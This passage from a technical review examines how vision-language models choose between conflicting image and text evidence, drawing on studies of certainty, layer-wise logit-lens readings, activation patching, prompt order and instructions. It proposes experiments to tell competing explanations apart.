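Barua and colleagues found some evidence that trivial changes can overturn a choice. When they swapped the option letters in their multiple-choice check, the models did not choose the same answer both times in 20 to 25% of cases. The only options were the image answer and the text answer, so the test couldn't show whether the models would have given a third. The cases ranged from undamaged sources to ruined ones, so the share of inconsistent choices may be higher where both sources are poor.

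On the photographs Deng and colleagues used, an irrelevant passage changed LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy only from 79.45% to 79.43%, and GPT-4o's from 78.4% to 78.8%. These small changes are weak evidence against near-ties, because an irrelevant passage could turn wrong guesses into right ones about as often as the reverse. Models are also probably sure of most photographs, so the average would hide a lot of instability in the few they are unsure of.

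### The same answer in different words

Some answers counted as "neither" may follow the picture or the passage. For example, a model might answer "pepper" when given only the picture, "broccoli" when given only the passage, and "green pepper" when given both. Exact matching counts "green pepper" as neither answer, even though the model followed the picture.

A model that splits its probability between two wordings of the same answer looks unsure even if it is sure what it sees, so such cases would tend to occur where both certainties are low. A small change in the prompt can then make the model switch from one wording to the other.

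Asking for "a single word or phrase" reduces this problem on photographs but doesn't remove it. Answers about documents can vary more in their wording. For example, one question in the *Supplementary Material of Words or Vision* asks when a session takes place, and the correct answer is "12:25 to 12:58 p.m.", which a model could write in half a dozen ways.

Qwen2-VL-7B's results suggest that differences in wording are common even on photographs. A matching passage raised its accuracy from 85.5% to 92.8%, yet its text preference ratio with matching passages was only 13%. These figures are hard to reconcile if every conflict was a real disagreement:

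- The image answer was wrong for about 15% of questions.
- The text answer was probably wrong for about 11%, which was the figure for Molmo-7B-D.
- The two answers could therefore really disagree on at most about a quarter of the questions.
- Following the text in 13% of those conflicts would change the answer to about 3% of all questions, which is less than half of the 7-point gain.

The rest of the gain probably came from joint answers that agreed with the passage in different words, or many of the counted conflicts were only differences in wording. If the grid includes matching passages, rewording could account for much of its low-certainty cell.

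### Refusals

Deng and colleagues expected models given only an irrelevant passage to guess or to write something like "I don't know". In that test, GPT-4o answered 18.7% of the photograph questions correctly and Molmo-7B-D answered 35.4%. GPT-4o did slightly better than Molmo when both were given the photographs. Its lower score without them may mean that it refused more often where Molmo guessed, but the paper doesn't report refusals.

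A refusal doesn't always count as "Other". If a model answers "unknown" when given only an irrelevant passage, and "unknown" again when given both the passage and the image, the two answers match and the case counts as following the text. The case also won't be in the low-certainty cell if the model gives "unknown" a probability of 0.95 from the passage alone, because its text certainty is then 0.95.

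Refusals can therefore explain that cell only if models guess from each source alone and then refuse when they have both. Recent work suggests that this is uncommon, though a contradiction might well prompt it. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) altered answerable questions to make them unanswerable and tested three leading models on 2,079 examples. With ordinary prompts, the models rarely abstained. They did abstain when the image or text was missing, but they tried to reconcile degraded or contradictory evidence. A simple rule based on confidence worked better than letting the models decide when to abstain, which suggests that they often answer despite low confidence.

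Other studies also found that many models, though not all, answer questions they lack the information to answer. *VisionTrap* (2025) gave models surreal images with unanswerable questions, and LLaVA failed to abstain in 99% of cases when the question came with answer options. *OneScene-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can combine several views of a scene. In a run without any images, Qwen3-VL-32B, InternVL3.5-38B and LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B never refused to answer. Gemma-4-31B refused all the questions about consistency between views and 293 of 300 about spatial relations, but only 21 of 700 about counting. A model's refusal rate on one kind of question may therefore be a poor predictor of its rate on another.

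When models don't refuse, they may invent support for an answer. The *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) includes a case in which all three inputs to the model MiniCPM had been replaced and none contained a cat. The text was a passage about Black Beauty, the horse in Anna Sewell's novel. MiniCPM concluded that the subject was a cat, on the grounds that being born on a farm fits the life of a cat. This is only one example, and Deng and colleagues would count it as following the text if MiniCPM also answered "cat" from the passage alone. The benchmark also has examples of models abstaining when they should have answered.

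Of the four explanations for what happens when the model is unsure of both the text and the image, refusals are probably the least important, at least for the open models. There is too little evidence to rank the other three.

### Unsure of both, or equally sure of both?

Later studies of certainty reveal little about models that are unsure of both sources, partly because relative uncertainty can be zero whether a model is very sure of both or very unsure of both. In either case, it is hard to predict whether the model will follow the text or the image, but there is little reason to expect an answer that follows neither unless the model is unsure of both.

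In both halves of the table, the image and text probabilities for the triangle mirror each other, so the entropies are equal and the relative uncertainty is zero. Yet orange gets 12% in one half and 75% in the other.

Zhang and colleagues leave answers that match neither source out of the ratio they plot, so their result only describes which source the model follows when it follows one. The curves could look the same even if the model had given neither answer in half of the uncertain cases. In the less certain half of their cases, the balance point shifts slightly towards zero. They interpret this as a sign that when the model is already unsure of one source, the relative difficulty of the other more easily sways its choice. Their explanation of hesitation, in which a model wavers between the two answers from layer to layer, applies to closely matched sources, whether both are easy or both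 are hard.

Barua and colleagues' sum can't reveal a third answer either, because it compares only two answers. In the unsure case, the triangle's log-odds of "blue" against "red" are −2.1 from the picture and +2.1 from the passage. In the clear case, they are −4.5 and +4.5. Both pairs add up to zero, so the sum predicts an even split between red and blue in both cases, even though orange is the most likely answer in the unsure case.

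However, their inputs would suit a study of this question, because about 69,000 of them combine a damaged picture with a damaged passage. Letting the models answer freely on these inputs would show how often they give neither answer and how that share grows with the damage.

### How to tell the explanations apart

To tell the four explanations apart, an experiment could vary whether the two sources share a second choice while keeping the model about equally unsure of each. Counting "neither" answers wouldn't be enough, because all four explanations predict some.

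Take a picture of a triangle whose color lies between red and orange, and pair it with one of two passages:

- "The triangle is blue, or possibly orange. The square is green."
- "The triangle is blue, or possibly green. The square is orange."

Both passages leave two colors open for the triangle, but only the first allows a color that the picture also supports. Because the passages contain the same words, a tendency to copy color words from the prompt shouldn't favor "orange" much more with one than with the other. Researchers would keep the cases where the model answers "red" from the picture and "blue" from either passage, and check that it is about as certain with one passage as with the other.

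They would then run each pair with several rewordings of the passage and sort the answers by meaning. They could use the method from *CLASH* (2025), a benchmark for detecting contradictions between images and text. A language model sorts each answer into one of four groups: it matches the image answer, matches the text answer, points out a conflict, or does none of these. The language model is instructed to ignore differences in synonyms, plurals and capital letters. If the image and text answers are "red" and "green", an answer of "yellow" goes into the last group, but so would "I don't know", so the experiment would need a separate group for refusals. It would also help to separate wrong answers that were among the options in the prompt from those that were not, as Hua and colleagues do in their caption tests.

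The explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | Typical joint answer | What should change the result |
|---|---|---|
| A third answer fits both sources | "Orange", much more often with the first passage | Moving "orange" from the triangle to the square |
| Near-tie | Various colors, with little difference between the passages | Any rewording of the passage |
| Different wording | "Dark red" where the image answer was "red" | Comparing answers by meaning |
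| Refusal | "Unknown" | Telling the model that it must name a color |

Deng and colleagues' brand-recognition prompt already includes an instruction of the last kind, which is to name a brand even if the model is not sure. Comparing answers with and without that instruction would be an easy first test for refusals.

Researchers could use the probability of every color in the question-only and single-source runs to calculate in advance which color the model should give for each picture and passage if it combines the sources. If the model usually gives that color, even when the passage is reworded, it is probably combining them. For the first passage, "orange" would also be the most sensible answer, since it is the only color that both the picture and the passage allow.

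## What happens inside the model as it chooses?

Near its balance point, a model follows text and image about equally often. Its final probabilities don't show how it arrives at either answer. Vision-language models process their input through a stack of layers (32 in LLaVA-1.5-7B), and several groups have examined the layers before the last to see how the model chooses.

### The logit lens

For each input token, the model keeps a long list of numbers called a hidden state, and each layer adds to these numbers. After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state at the final position by a fixed matrix. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, which the model converts into a probability.

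The logit lens applies this last step early. If *h*_ℓ is the hidden state after layer ℓ and *W*_U is the matrix, then

$$\text{logits}_\ell = \text{LayerNorm}(h_\ell)\,W_U$$

LayerNorm rescales the hidden state, as it does before the model's final step. The token with the highest logit is the answer the model would give if it stopped at layer ℓ. The difference between two tokens' logits is the log-odds between them. For the pizza, the logit for "pepper" might be 1 higher than the logit for "broccoli" at layer 18 but 3 lower at the last layer, so the model answers "broccoli".

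But the model doesn't stop at layer 18. *PatchLens* (2026) explains that later layers may overwrite a token that leads at layer 10, and that the leading tokens may not include information the model relies on later.

### Switches between the two answers

For each of their conflicts between a picture and a passage, Zhang and colleagues recorded the model's top token at every layer. They counted one oscillation each time the top token switched from the image answer to the text answer or back. They ignored irrelevant tokens in between, so the sequence "red", "the", "blue" counts as one oscillation.

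They called a conflict ambiguous if its relative uncertainty was within 0.5 of the model's balance point, and clear otherwise. This range is fairly wide. For a model with a balance point of −1, it includes every conflict where the text-only entropy is about 14% to 60% of the image-only entropy.

All the models oscillated more in ambiguous conflicts than in clear ones. LLaVA-1.6-7B, for example, averaged 1.43 oscillations in ambiguous conflicts and 0.71 in clear ones. As a control, Zhang and colleagues used passages that gave the conflicting color to a different object. For a red square, the passage might state that the triangle is blue. LLaVA-1.5-7B averaged only 0.35 oscillations with these passages, so a second color word in the prompt is not enough to produce many. This average can't be compared directly with the 0.71 for LLaVA-1.6-7B, which is a different model.

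An average of 1.43 switches per conflict is also fewer than the word "oscillation" suggests. For example, 57 conflicts in 100 could have had one switch, meaning the model's leading answer changed once and stayed changed, and the other 43 could have had two.

The researchers also tracked the log-odds across the layers in their example with one picture and three passages. With the direct statement, the log-odds quickly favored the text answer, while with the indirect clue they firmly favored the image answer. With the two linked statements, they stayed near zero throughout.

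A heatmap of many conflicts shows a similar pattern. Where relative uncertainty is far from the middle of its range, one answer clearly leads from the early or middle layers onward. Near the middle, the difference between the two answers' logits stays close to zero for many layers. If each point on the heatmap averages several conflicts, this is weaker evidence of indecision than it seems. About half of the conflicts near the balance point end with the text answer and half with the image answer, so differences of +4 and −4 would cancel out even if the model never switched between answers. The oscillation counts avoid this problem because the researchers counted switches within each conflict.

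### Does the switching cause the choice?

Zhang and colleagues treat oscillation as the mechanism behind a model's hesitation. They found that the two occur together, but they did not change anything inside the model to see whether its answer changed.

A near-tie between two answers could produce both the ambiguity and the switches in which answer leads. If the two have almost the same logit at every layer, a small adjustment at any layer can change which one leads, but not if one is far ahead. Ambiguous conflicts would then have more switches even if the switches had no influence on the final answer.

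*Beyond Fixed Biases* also reports that fine-tuning a model on conflicts near the balance point reliably shifted its preference and suppressed the oscillations, whereas training on conflicts where one source dominates did not generalize. This is useful for changing a model's preference, but it doesn't settle the causal question. Fine-tuning changes the whole model, and a model that has learned to favor one source strongly will have fewer near-ties.

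Some of the switches may also be errors from the logit lens, which reads middle layers as if they stored information in the same format as the last layer. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that this often fails in text-only models. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21, and in most layers it systematically overrated some tokens. If it overrated "blue" at layer 20 and "red" at layer 21, a steady near-tie between them would look like a switch. The paper's alternative, the tuned lens, learns a separate correction for each layer, but Zhang and colleagues do not mention using one.

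*Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a "silent phase" from layer 0 to layer 16 in the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5. The correct answer begins to stand out only around layer 21, so a switch between answers at layer 8 would mean little.

Two findings make it unlikely that early noise explains the whole result. *Beyond Fixed Biases* places the oscillations in the middle to late layers, where the lens should work better. Random flips between the two colors in early readings should also have appeared in the control, but LLaVA-1.5-7B had few switches there. The control is weaker evidence against small errors in late layers, because its text no longer supports the second color and a small error would rarely put that color ahead.

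### A late turn towards the text

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong*, found a simpler pattern in LLaVA-1.6-7B. They paired photographs with passages that contradicted them and computed the log-odds of the image answer against the text answer at each layer. When the model followed the image, the image answer led on average at every layer. When the model followed the text, the image answer led through the early and middle layers, and the text answer overtook it in the late ones. Zhang and colleagues would count that as a single oscillation.

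The researchers also found the sharpest change in each model's predictions after the early layers and compared the average log-odds before and after it. The log-odds moved towards the text in 85% of the conflicts where the model followed the text, and towards the image in 89% of those where it followed the image. These percentages are less surprising than they seem, because if the image answer leads at first and the model finally gives the text answer, the log-odds have to move towards the text at some point.

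The fact that the image answer led at all in conflicts that the text won is more informative. Li and colleagues used this to build a correction that mixes a middle layer's logits into the final ones when that layer's confident prediction is about to lose. Across five models, it raised accuracy on conflict benchmarks by up to 9.4 percentage points, so the middle layers contain usable information about the picture. But the gain doesn't prove that the late layers had overridden a decision, because the image is always right on these benchmarks and almost any change that favors images would help.

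The confidence that triggers the correction is the probability of the leading answer at a middle layer when the model has both the picture and the passage. Li and colleagues did not measure how confident the model was when given only one of them, so their results can't show whether the model shifts towards the text in late layers mainly when it is more confident in the text.

### Detecting a conflict and resolving it

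A model's hidden states may show signs that text and image disagree, separate from the answer it gives. Nguyen, Michaels and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Understanding Modality Conflict in Vision-Language Models*, looked for such signs in LLaVA-OneVision-7B, which they chose because it followed text and image about equally often. Each of their 5,600 examples pairs a small picture of one shape, such as a blue circle, with a caption that names a different color.

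From layer 10 onward, a linear probe (a simple classifier) could tell from the model's hidden states, with high accuracy, whether the picture and caption conflict. To prevent shortcuts, the test used colors that were not in the probe's training examples. The data also included captions that name a color for a different shape and so don't conflict with the picture, which kept the probe from succeeding by counting color words.

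Nguyen and colleagues then compared the probe's estimate of conflict with resolution confidence, their term for the probability of the image answer minus that of the text answer when the model has both sources. When this difference was near zero, the estimate was consistently high. When the model strongly favored one answer, the estimate was lower on average and more variable.

A strong sign of conflict did not predict whether the model would follow the text or the image. Across examples with that sign, the model's preference ranged from almost none to a strong preference for either source. The researchers conclude that detecting a conflict and resolving it are probably separate processes. The model's attention, which determines how much each token draws on the others, gives some support for this conclusion. Attention to the caption's color word differed between conflicting and harmless examples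 in earlier layers, and between text-following and image-following examples in later ones.

This evidence is also correlational, as Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge. A classifier may find information in the hidden states that the model never uses. Resolution confidence measures the model's certainty about its joint answer, not about either source alone.

### Changing the hidden states

Researchers can use activation patching to test what causes an answer. They run the model on two inputs, copy part of its internal state from one run into the other, and check whether the answer changes.

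Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, did this with pictures of objects in unusual colors, such as a blue banana. The picture conflicts with what the model has learned about bananas, not with a passage of text. That learned knowledge is closer to the question-only guess that Barua and colleagues subtract than to their text evidence.

Researchers used the logit lens to find the layer at which the image answer ("blue") first takes a stable lead over the expected one ("yellow"). In ten models, this happened on average between 36% and 71% of the way through the layers. Simple classifiers could detect the color in the hidden states much earlier, and did so about equally well whether the model went on to answer "blue" or "yellow". This is good evidence that most errors do not come from failing to detect the color.

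The researchers also report that a model's success rate correlates strongly (0.85) with the gap between the two answers' logits at the last layer, and only weakly (0.20) with how strongly its hidden states reflect the changed color. The first correlation explains little because they count a success when the image answer has the higher last-layer logit, so the gap is nearly the outcome itself. The gap measures the model's confidence when it has both the text and the image, and they did not measure its certainty from either source alone.

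In the patching experiment, the researchers copied hidden states from a run with an ordinary yellow banana into the run with the blue one, around the layer where "blue" becomes the leading answer. Copying the states at every token changed 60 to 84% of the answers from the image answer to the expected one. Copying only the image tokens had most or all of the same effect. This is less dramatic than it sounds, because copying states that come from a picture of a yellow banana is a lot like swapping the picture halfway through.

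The result for the last token matters more for the oscillations, because the logit lens readings come from that token. Copying the last token's hidden state alone changed the answer in only 0 to 1% of cases. At that depth, the model can apparently still retrieve the color from the image tokens, whichever answer the last token's state favors. If the same is true when a passage contradicts a picture, a change in the leading answer halfway through the layers may have little effect on the final answer.

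Nooralahzadeh and colleagues found something similar when they tried to make models follow the picture more often. In InternVL2, adjusting the hidden states at layer 3 raised accuracy by 3.4 to 3.8 percentage points, while adjusting them at the crossover layer raised it by at most 0.3. They conclude that the decision becomes visible at the crossover, but that earlier layers are a better place to change it.

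Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination*, tested more directly how text overrides a picture. They compared a question with a false premise about a picture to a neutral question about the same picture, and patched individual attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. In all five models, some heads pushed the answer towards the false premise and others towards the picture. The influence towards the picture was concentrated in fewer heads than the influence towards the false premise.

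They then switched heads off while the models answered. Without the heads that favored the premise, LLaVA-NeXT-7B followed false premises about objects in 22% of cases instead of 44%, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B in 23% instead of 29%. Switching off the opposing heads had the reverse effect, and switching off random heads changed little. So these heads influence which source the models follow. The researchers recorded the outcome and the log-odds between the two answers with both sources present, but not the model's certainty about either source alone.

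In their caption tests, Hua and colleagues found heads with a different role. These "router heads" promote the answer from whichever source the instruction asks about, and the researchers could improve performance by manipulating them.

*Mechanistic Analysis and Inference-Time Control of Modality Conflict in VLMs* (2026) applies patching to cases where an image and a statement directly conflict. On its dataset, CLEVR-CONFLICT, LLaVA-v1.6 followed the image in 9.2% of cases and Qwen2.5-VL in 80.7%. In the logit lens analysis, LLaVA's answer stabilized in the middle layers, while Qwen's leading answer flipped sharply in the late layers.

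The researchers then replaced the output of the MLPs in the layers where each model settles. An MLP is the part of a layer that processes each token separately. The replacement flipped 73.3% of the cases where Qwen had followed the text, but only 23.4% of those where LLaVA had. Further tests suggest that the MLPs amplify a preference for the text only when a conflicting statement has already triggered it.

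The paper's abstract attributes the gap to architecture, with the relevant processing concentrated in a few places in Qwen and spread out in LLaVA. But the two percentages refer to very different sets of cases. Qwen rarely follows the text, and in many of the cases where it does, the text may have won only narrowly. LLaVA follows the text in almost every case, probably often by a wide margin. Narrow wins should be easier to flip in any model.

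The abstract reports which source won but mentions no measure of certainty. Running each model on the picture and the statement separately would help test the two explanations. If Qwen's flips clustered near its balance point, and LLaVA flipped just as often near its own, the gap would come largely from how closely matched the sources were. If Qwen still flipped far more often than LLaVA at the same distance from the balance point, the architectural explanation would be more convincing.

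## What changes the choice when confidence stays the same?

Researchers measure a model's confidence in a source by giving it only that source and the question. When the model gets both sources, the picture can come before or after the passage, with the question last. This order doesn't affect the confidence measurements, because each uses only one source. If one source supports "pepper" and the other "broccoli", the model may answer "broccoli" in one order and "pepper" in the other. A rule that uses only confidence would predict the same answer for both orders, so it must get one of them wrong.

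If order flips the answer on 60% of questions, a rule that predicts the answer without considering order will be wrong for at least one of the two orders on each of those questions, so its accuracy over both orders can't exceed 70%.

### Swapping the picture and the passage

In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, Lee, Yoon and Kim tried the swap on 13 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They asked each model every question five times without a passage and kept the questions it answered correctly every time. For each of these, they gave the model two passages supporting different wrong answers, one as text and the other as a picture of black text on a white background. Each passage appeared once in each format, so a more convincing passage would favor neither format on average.

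The model answered every prompt three times, and the researchers counted it as following a source only if all three responses matched that source's answer. Two responses of "broccoli" and one of "pepper" would count for neither. This rule excludes chance matches, but also many questions on which the model's answers vary.

If *I* is the share of cases in which the model follows the picture and *T* the share in which it follows the text, their image-over-text score is

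$$G = 100 \times \frac{I - T}{I + T}$$

The score runs from −100 (always the text) to +100 (always the picture). It is the text preference ratio on a different scale: a score of 0 is a ratio of 50%, and a score of −69 is a ratio of 84%. These are the results for some of the models on ConflictQA, a dataset of passages written by language models:

| Model | Score, picture first | Score, text first | Questions where the preference flips |
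|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +79 | +85 | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 | +2 | +63 | 16% |
| GPT-4o | +4 | −19 | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | −19 | +66 | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −69 | +74 | 60% |
| InternVL3-8B | −93 | +59 | 67% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | −82 | −86 | 1% |

Most of the open models moved towards whichever source came last, just before the question. Qwen2.5-VL-7B consistently gave the picture's answer in about 13% of cases when the picture came first and about 74% when it came second. Only 135 questions passed the filter for this model, but a change that large is unlikely to be noise.

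Changing the order of the text and picture changed which source the model favored in 8 of the 13 models on ConflictQA and in 6 of 13 on NQ-Swap, which takes real question-answering passages and replaces only the answer. The NQ-Swap count may be 7, because two tables in the paper conflict on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. With the picture first, one table gives a score of +33 and the other gives the underlying difference as −20 percentage points, but the two should have the same sign.

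In Lee and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 favored the picture in both orders on both datasets, and the two LLaVA models always favored the text. Lee and colleagues go too far for these models when they conclude that the preferred source is "essentially arbitrary" and that no single factor they examined reliably predicts it. The commercial models' scores also cover only a minority of cases. On ConflictQA, Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently followed one of the two passages only 33 to 42% of the time, perhaps because it often gave the correct answer it had learned in training.

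They did not examine certainty, so it could still predict much of the variation between questions within one order. Some of the factors they did examine may work by changing certainty. When they cut pictures into tiles as LLaVA does before giving them to Qwen2.5-VL, its score on NQ-Swap fell from +10 to −37, close to LLaVA's −35. In that test the model was given only one passage at a time, as text or as a picture, so measuring its certainty from the picture alone might well have revealed the change. Their pictures contain only text, so the results may not apply to photographs or charts.

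### Why Deng and colleagues found the opposite

Deng and colleagues also found that putting the text first made Phi3.5 follow the text more, with all three types of passage. Most open models in the ConflictQA test followed the text less when it came first.

*Same evidence, different judgments* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a good explanation. In the prompts of Deng and colleagues, the passage shares a block with the task instructions and a warning that the text may be wrong, so moving the passage also moved the instructions.

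Li and colleagues tested the effect of source order by swapping the photograph and its description, while keeping the instruction to answer from the image before both and the question after both. They used 480 photographs, each with a description that changes the one fact the question asks about, such as the color of a cup. Putting the photograph after the description made all three vision models answer from the image more often, by 12 to 28 percentage points. For example, Idefics3-8B's share of image answers on photographs from VQAv2 rose from 66.9% to 95.0%.

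When the description was about an unrelated picture, swapping the order changed the share of image answers by less than 3 points, so the photograph was probably no easier to read in the later position. Order affects the answer almost only when the sources disagree.

They then reran the original prompts of Deng and colleagues on Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Moving the image last lowered the share of correct image answers from 42.6% to 28.9%, the same direction as in the earlier model. In a smaller test, they kept the original instructions and warning but always placed them before both sources. Moving the image last lowered image answers by 28.6 points with the original prompts but raised them by 9.5 points with this fixed placement. The test used only about 20 examples, so the size of the reversal is uncertain, but the result agrees with their larger experiments. Nobody has run this test on Phi3.5 itself.

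Not every model favors the later source. *Tri-PvP* (2026), a benchmark of conflicts between images, audio and text, finds this pattern in Qwen2.5 but not in Gemma4. Gemma4 generally relies on text more when the text comes first, though it stays biased towards the image in most conditions whatever the order. GPT-4o also moved towards the text on ConflictQA when the text came first. Researchers therefore have to measure the direction of the order effect for each model.

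### The question has a position too

Swapping the positions of the text and image leaves the model's confidence in each one alone unchanged only if both stay on the same side of the question. In *Where the Image Sits*, Youzhi Zhang (2026) moved the image around in multiple-choice prompts that had no conflicting passage, and read each model's choice from the probabilities of the option letters. Across seven models and six datasets, moving the image from the start of the prompt to the end, after the question and options, changed 41.0% of the choices and lowered average accuracy from 70.8% to 52.2%. Moving it from the start to just before the question changed 4.2% of the choices and left accuracy the same.

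The drop was largest in the three models outside the Qwen family. Two of them are LLaVA models, whose standard prompt format always puts the image first, so an image at the end may be unfamiliar to them. But the direction of the effect is well supported, because Gupta and Gandelsman (2026), in *Test-Time Training for Modality Order Consistency in Vision-Language Models*, also found that three models did better on three benchmarks when the image came before the question.

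These results are compatible with the finding that models follow a later image more, because even the "last" image in Li and colleagues' conflict experiments comes before the question. But they do mean that a measurement of image-only confidence applies only to the prompt layout used to take it. If a researcher measures it with the image before the question, then puts the image after the question in the combined prompt, the measurement is of a different task.

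### An order effect inside the fitted weights

Barua and colleagues always used the order image, passage, question in their combined prompts. Their weighted sum has no term for order, so any order effect must show up elsewhere, most likely in the modality weights. If a model favors the later source, its text weight will be too high relative to its image weight.

Source order could matter for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which gave text 6 to 45% more weight than images. When Li and colleagues placed the image last, the same model's share of image answers rose by 15 to 18 percentage points. Part of its apparent preference for text may therefore be a preference for the later source. Qwen3.5-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash gave images more weight even though the image came first. If they also favor the later source, their preference for images is stronger than the weights suggest.

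The order of the sources could also shift the choice towards one of them by a fixed amount, however strong the evidence is. When Barua and colleagues added a constant to their formula, it favored the text for all four models on all three datasets, by 0.08 to 0.60 in log-odds. A shift towards the later source would produce this pattern, but so would a tendency to copy words from the passage. Repeating the experiment with the passage first would distinguish the two, since the constant should change sign only if it comes from the order.

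This doesn't undermine the formula's predictions for prompts in the same order, but it makes the weights a less pure measure of how a model treats text and images.

### Telling the model which source to use

An instruction added only to the combined prompt can also change which source the model follows without changing its single-source confidence. The simplest instructions seem to have little effect. When Deng and colleagues replaced "text" with "image" in the instruction "Please focus on the text to answer the question", Qwen2-VL-7B's average text preference ratio fell from 16.8% to 14.2%.

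That model already favored the image, so the instruction to focus on the image could not increase its preference much. LLaVA-NeXT-7B had much more room to improve, but the same instruction raised its accuracy on photographs with corrupted passages only from 28.7% to 34.3%.

Instructions don't remove the order effect either. Li and colleagues added the sentence "If the description conflicts with the image, prioritize the image", and the effect in their vision tests was still 89 to 145% of its original size.

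Other instructions have large, unexpected effects. Lee and colleagues asked two models to consider the text and the picture jointly, hoping for more balanced choices. On ConflictQA, Qwen2.5-VL-7B did become more balanced, moving from −69 to −18 with the picture first and from +74 to +46 with the text first. But GPT-5.4 became less balanced, moving from +2 to +71 with the picture first and from +63 to +80 with the text first. The instruction doesn't favor either source, so this result would have been hard to predict from its wording or from the model's confidence.

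### Reasoning before answering

The certainty measures describe answers that a model gives immediately, and it may answer differently if it reasons first. The only direct evidence in the main studies comes from Barua and colleagues, who checked their log-odds by having the models reason for up to 512 tokens before choosing between the two answers.

When swapping the option letters did not change the model's choice, that choice agreed with the log-odds 75 to 82% of the time. In the other 18 to 25% of these cases, the model chose the answer that ranked second in its immediate probabilities.

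In every case that Barua and colleagues discarded, the model chose a different answer after the swap, so only one of its two choices can agree with the log-odds. Including these cases lowers agreement further, to about 70 to 75%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Reasoning may not have caused all of this disagreement. In this check, Barua and colleagues also changed the format from scoring two free-standing answers to choosing between listed options, and they did not run the multiple-choice version without reasoning.

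Agreement depended heavily on how strong the preference was, and fell to 63–69% where the log-odds were closest to zero. But GLM-4.6V-Flash still overturned nearly one in five strong preferences.

### Close conflicts

The same is probably true of order. Suppose moving the picture to second place shifts the log-odds by 1 towards "pepper". Log-odds of +0.5 would become −0.5, flipping the answer from "broccoli" to "pepper", but log-odds of +4 would become +3, and the model would still answer "broccoli". A shift changes the answer only if it moves the log-odds past zero, so order should matter most when the two sources are nearly balanced after accounting for the model's standing preference.

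This is an inference, because none of these studies sorted its order flips by certainty, but some of their numbers fit it. On one set of photographs, the swap moved the log-odds by an average of 3.83 in Idefics3-8B and only 0.65 in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, yet the share of image answers still rose by 17 points in Qwen, compared with 27 in Idefics3. The smaller shift could change so many answers only if Qwen's log-odds were already near zero in many of the conflicts.

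Similarly, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka found in earlier work on text-only models that reordering multiple-choice options changed performance by about 13 to 85%, according to *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026). They attributed this to questions on which the model is uncertain between its top choices.

Order might also have such a large effect in Lee and colleagues' experiments because the two sources were nearly balanced. Three of their models could transcribe the pictures almost perfectly, and every passage appeared in both formats. Neither source was systematically harder to read, so a small influence either way could decide many of the conflicts. Order should matter much less when a blurred photograph is paired with a clear statement.

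For most models, changing the order flipped fewer answers on NQ-Swap than on ConflictQA (29% against 60% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B). This doesn't fit the account above so well, because the competing passages in NQ-Swap are nearly identical apart from the answer and should be even more closely balanced than the separately written ones in ConflictQA. Lee and colleagues suspect that the format of a source matters more when the passages differ more. Requiring all three responses to agree may also hide flips on NQ-Swap, where Qwen2.5-VL-7B consistently followed one of the sources in only 61 to 66% of cases, compared with 86% on ConflictQA.

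A direct test of this inference would be to run each conflict with the two sources in both orders and plot how the share of flipped choices varies with relative uncertainty. If the inference is right, the flips should cluster around the model's balance point. If they are spread evenly, order can change the model's choice even when it is sure of one source and unsure of the other.

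## Does following the surer source make the answer more often right?

A model that always followed the surer source would be predictable but often wrong. When it has only the passage about broccoli florets, "broccoli" is the only sensible answer, so the model should be very sure of it. That confidence reflects how clearly the passage supports the answer, and the passage can still be false. When Deng and colleagues gave three models only the corrupted passages for the photograph questions, the models answered 16 to 19% of the questions correctly.

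Suppose only two answers are possible, and a model is 98% sure of "broccoli" from the passage and 90% sure of "pepper" from the picture. If the question favors neither answer and the sources are independent, adding the log-odds for broccoli gives 3.9 − 2.2 = 1.7, or an 85% chance of broccoli. But if one passage in five is false, even a passage that plainly says "broccoli" should make the model only 80% sure, a log-odds of 1.4. The sum is then 1.4 − 2.2 = −0.8, so pepper is the better answer, with a probability of 69%.

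The right discount depends on how often passages are false, which the model usually can't tell from the passage itself. Modality weights below 1 discount the text, but Barua and colleagues fitted theirs to models' observed behavior, so those weights don't necessarily give the right discount.

### Right passages and wrong ones

A model that used text well would follow right passages more often than wrong ones. The first two columns below give the text preference ratio on photographs for each kind of passage, from the *Supplementary Material of Words or Vision*. The last two are calculated from the accuracies in the same tables. For example, GPT-4o got 21.6% of the questions wrong from the photograph alone. Right passages raised its accuracy by 10.9 percentage points, correcting a net 50% of those errors.

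| Model | Follows right passages | Follows wrong passages | Errors corrected by right passages (net) | Correct answers lost to wrong passages (net) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69% | 27% | 50% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet | 50% | 10% | 33% | None |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 86% | 86% | 63% | 64% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 13% | 29% | 50% | 41% |

GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet seem to recognize false passages, but they could show the same pattern just by following whichever source they are surer of. Correct passages conflict mainly with photographs the model has misread, and it is probably less sure of those readings. False passages conflict with nearly every photograph, and GPT-4o reads about 78% of them correctly.

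Suppose GPT-4o follows the text in 15% of conflicts where its image answer is right and in 70% of those where it is wrong. Its ratio would then be 70% with right passages and 0.78 × 15 + 0.22 × 70 = 27% with wrong ones, almost exactly its actual figures. This explanation is an inference, because Deng and colleagues did not report certainty separately for right and wrong passages. GPT-4o may also find some of the false passages implausible, or the true answer may already have been its second choice from the photograph, so that the image evidence against a right passage was weak.

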